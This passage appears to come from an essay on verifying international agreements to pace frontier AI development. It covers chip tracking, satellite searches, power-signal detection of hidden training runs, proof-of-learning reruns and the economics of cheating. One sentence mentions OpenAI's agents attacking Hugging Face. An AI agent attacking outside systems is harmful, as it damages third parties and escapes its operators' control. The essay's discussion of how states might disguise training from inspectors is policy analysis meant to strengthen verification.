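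A method for auditing chip use is a good candidate for rivals to share because measuring a training run does not teach anyone how to train a better model. Inspectors could still learn about a data centre's equipment and security, so the safest methods measure the chip from outside, without access to its internal workings.

### Nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Washington had a selfish reason to share them, since a Soviet weapon fired by a rogue officer could have killed Americans. It withheld sensitive information about the weapons, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without it.

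The United States later refused China similar help. When Beijing asked for information about the locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration decided that answering would reveal too much about American weapon designs. By then engineers had built more complicated locks deep into the weapons, so it was harder to describe the locks without also describing the weapons. In 2011 the two countries agreed to cooperate on a less sensitive subject by setting up a centre in Beijing to train people to guard and account for nuclear material.

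Rivals have also tested verification methods together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the force of a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, while each side kept the design of its explosive secret. Two years later, both countries ratified a treaty limiting such tests. Disputes over verification had helped delay ratification since 1974.

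The closest AI equivalent to an early lock is probably a simple way to make sure an agent stops when ordered to. A company could explain how it cuts off an agent's passwords and running programs without describing the model. As with the locks, sharing may get harder if developers build the safeguards into the model itself.

### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatories from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

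The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They were particularly concerned about automated AI development, or recursive self-improvement, which Amodei's essay warned of about six weeks later.

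Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone may lose. Slowing down first would be less risky if a company could reliably see what its competitors were doing.

OpenAI backed the request in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. In September, the lawmakers who were lead authors of three state AI laws called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

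The open letter asked only the US government for help, but an international effort without the Chinese government could not check the Chinese companies that American developers most fear losing to. The signatories also did not specify what the tools would be. Researchers have proposed many, and a few are now beyond the design stage.

### What inspectors would have to establish

The paper by Baker and colleagues is a working paper, published before formal peer review and based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It deals with projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A company or government would first declare its large data centres and what it does with them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

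1. The declared work really happened as described.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no large data centres that inspectors don't know about.

A cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in each of the first three areas but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a cheat will build one and have an 80 per cent chance of going undetected.

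### Counting chips and finding buildings

Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips rather than electricity or algorithms, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips over searching for rogue data centres.

Existing records of AI chips are incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. It matched only 15 per cent of all the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

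New chips are easier to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and track it to a data centre. But Chinese companies also make AI chips at home, so the records would be complete only if Beijing let inspectors into those factories too.

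Inspectors could check that a chip is where its owner says it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one method, in which trusted servers measure how quickly the chip answers a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The paper suggests that export controls would be a good way to test tools for later international agreements.

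Beijing might reject the tools for that reason, given its earlier suspicions about the H20 chip. It would be more likely to accept location checks if Chinese engineers had helped design them and American data centres had to answer the same messages.

Governments can use satellites to find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but smaller sites are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings. They conclude that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of the verification system to fail.

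### Inspection and power signals

At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar, and the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly supplements visits with round-the-clock surveillance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also restrict the connections between chips, because chips have to exchange much more data to train a large model than to answer users' questions with an existing one. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

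Sinha objected to Amodei's speed limit because counting chips does not show what they are doing. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) partly answered this objection. In normal large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The researchers hid training runs among chips that were supposedly answering users, then tried to detect the runs with a power meter outside the chips. Inspectors can check the statistical test they used at any time without causing extra false alarms.

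The test caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more computing power to produce an equally good model, which would stretch a 100-day secret run to 193 days. The researchers tested only the disguises they thought of, and a government with a larger budget might find better ones. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) took a similar approach, using the current drawn by Nvidia's H200 chips.

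To solve the problem raised in the open letter and control the pace of automated AI development, inspectors would need some access to records of what the models had been asked to do. Even a perfect power meter would not be enough, because a model uses electricity in much the same way whether it is writing code for a paying customer or for its own successor.

Those records could come from the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all data entering or leaving a data centre as "fingerprints", short codes that change if anyone alters the data. If inspectors later doubted a declaration, the owner would have to produce data that matched the fingerprints.

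Chips can also provide evidence of how they are being used. Many already have secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run, and some offer confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed area. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions of confidential computing. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, a serious weakness when the possible hacker is a state with physical access to the chip.

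### Rerunning part of a training run

A developer can prove what it trained through a method usually called *proof-of-learning*. It saves copies of the model during training and lists the data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors choose some of these intervals, repeat the training and check that they arrive at the same copies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this method and proposals for tamper-proof boxes that would record a chip's work and erase their secret keys if anyone broke in.

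Inspectors need to repeat only a fraction of a training run. If a developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches and falsifies 20, inspectors who rerun 100 stretches at random have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one false one, using a tenth of the computation of the full run.

Chips don't always give exactly the same result when they repeat a computation, so inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a developer could try to hide cheating within that margin. Inspectors also need computers that both sides trust, because the developer will not let a rival's officials take away the model and data.

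### People and spies

Employees may report violations that instruments miss. Governments could reward whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence services without waiting for new technology. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. As AI systems do more research by themselves, fewer people will know what a laboratory is working on.

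Whistleblowing would also probably work less well in China, where the state controls the press and the courts. American officials could reasonably complain that American violations were more likely to be exposed than Chinese ones. They would have to rely on intelligence to detect what Chinese whistleblowers couldn't reveal, and they already gather intelligence without Beijing's consent.

| Method | What exists now | What it still needs |
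|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Estimates that link 78 per cent of chips to an owner | A register both governments trust, including Chinese-made chips |
| Satellites | Reliable detection of sites above about 10 megawatts | A way to find smaller sites |
| Inspectors and cameras | Long experience at nuclear sites | Agreed rules for entering AI data centres |
| Features inside chips | Secure boot and confidential computing | Protection against an attack by a state |
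| Network recorders | Designs | Working devices and ways to analyse the data |
| Power meters | Successful experiments | Trials at full scale against skilled cheats |
| Partial reruns | Published methods | Trusted computers and better detection of fakes |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now | Protection for informants and evidence of how well they work |

Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to deal with every technical problem they identified. But they expect cheaters will be able to get around the chip features, network recorders and sensors until researchers make much more progress.

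### How long a hidden training run would take

Agreements could limit training by the total number of calculations. A run's total is the number of chips, multiplied by each chip's speed, the share of that speed it achieves in practice and the length of the run in seconds. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that for 90 days:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

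That is about three times the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model in California's AI law. A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips would need 900 days to do the same work, ten times as long. Inspectors would have almost two and a half years to find a site just large enough for satellites to detect reliably.

Better algorithms shorten that time. Suppose that each year researchers need only a third as much computation to train an equally good model, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the decade to 2023. If the cheat waits a year and uses the newer methods, the run takes 300 days and ends on day 665 instead of day 900, so waiting produces the model sooner.

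A cheater can also spread the work across several sites. Ten buildings, each with 1,000 chips, would use about 1 megawatt apiece, far less than satellites can reliably detect. Slow connections between the sites make training less efficient, but developers have found ways for each site to work alone for a while between exchanges of results. If this arrangement wasted a fifth of the computing power, the original run would take 1,125 days, or 375 days with a year of improvements in algorithms.

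A government could respond by lowering the limit on computation, but it would then have to monitor more companies and smaller buildings. It could also limit research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors might check such limits, while warning that others could misuse the methods or learn from them how to evade detection. A free country seems very unlikely to search its scientists' notebooks for such research, and Beijing seems almost as unlikely to let foreign inspectors do so in China.

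Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any fixed limit on computing power can last forever. Verification could still give governments time to study new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### Whether cheating pays

A country has reason to cheat if the gain from cheating undetected, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, is larger than the loss from being caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the loss is three times the gain, deterring cheating requires more than a 25 per cent chance that inspectors will discover the violation in time.

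Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of finding the hidden site in any 90-day period. The same inspectors become less and less of a deterrent as algorithms improve:

| Start of the hidden run | Length | Chance of discovery before it ends | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 900 days | 65 per cent | Yes |
| After one year | 300 days | 30 per cent | Barely |
| After two years | 100 days | 11 per cent | No |

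These figures are only illustrative, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model of a pause. In the model, cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In one calibration, verified safety research by both sides keeps the agreement stable until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring keeps it stable until month 31.8. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code. The decimals deserve little weight, but the direction of the result is easy to check by hand.

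Gan's model also includes the drafting effect that ChinaTalk described, so a leader who pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. This makes a pause somewhat safer for Washington but also less attractive to Beijing.

The deterrent also depends on how countries respond to what inspectors find. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, from resuming one's own development to sanctions, export controls and military attacks. If the evidence is unclear, they suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely or request a temporary shutdown. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten China with. It could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, and withdraw the offer after a violation.

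### Whether inspectors would learn too much

A model's weights are among the most valuable secrets a company owns, and neither government would let a rival's inspectors copy them. But inspectors often need only a yes-or-no answer. A sealed computer could give them one such answer a day, releasing one bit of information each time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, contains eight trillion bits, so copying it at that rate would take about 22 billion years.

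This calculation assumes that the computer is sealed. A hidden flaw could let the whole model leak within hours, so both sides would need to examine the hardware and software beforehand. They could also limit the instruments' precision. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly over each other's territory, limited the sharpness of aerial photographs and let the host country inspect the equipment before take-off. The treaty lost political support, and the United States withdrew in 2020.

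Military planners have a different worry, which is that an adversary could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. AI companies already announce many of their largest sites, so the list would reveal little new about those.

The United States and China also accept international inspections of civilian chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country can cover equipment or restrict access to protect trade secrets, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions. David Sacks has claimed that the United States could not verify Chinese promises. If he means that Beijing never lets inspectors in, the claim is too sweeping, although a data centre is more sensitive than most chemical plants.

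Chinese scientists have helped to put verification on the agenda by signing the Venice and Shanghai statements, but their signatures do not commit the Chinese government to accepting inspectors.

The two countries could start with a small version of the 1988 experiment. Each would train an open-weight model in one of its own data centres while the other's scientists tried to tell from a power meter when training was taking place. Neither side would learn anything about the other's best models. Researchers have already posted recordings of the H200's power use online, so laboratories in Beijing or Shanghai can start practising without needing permission.
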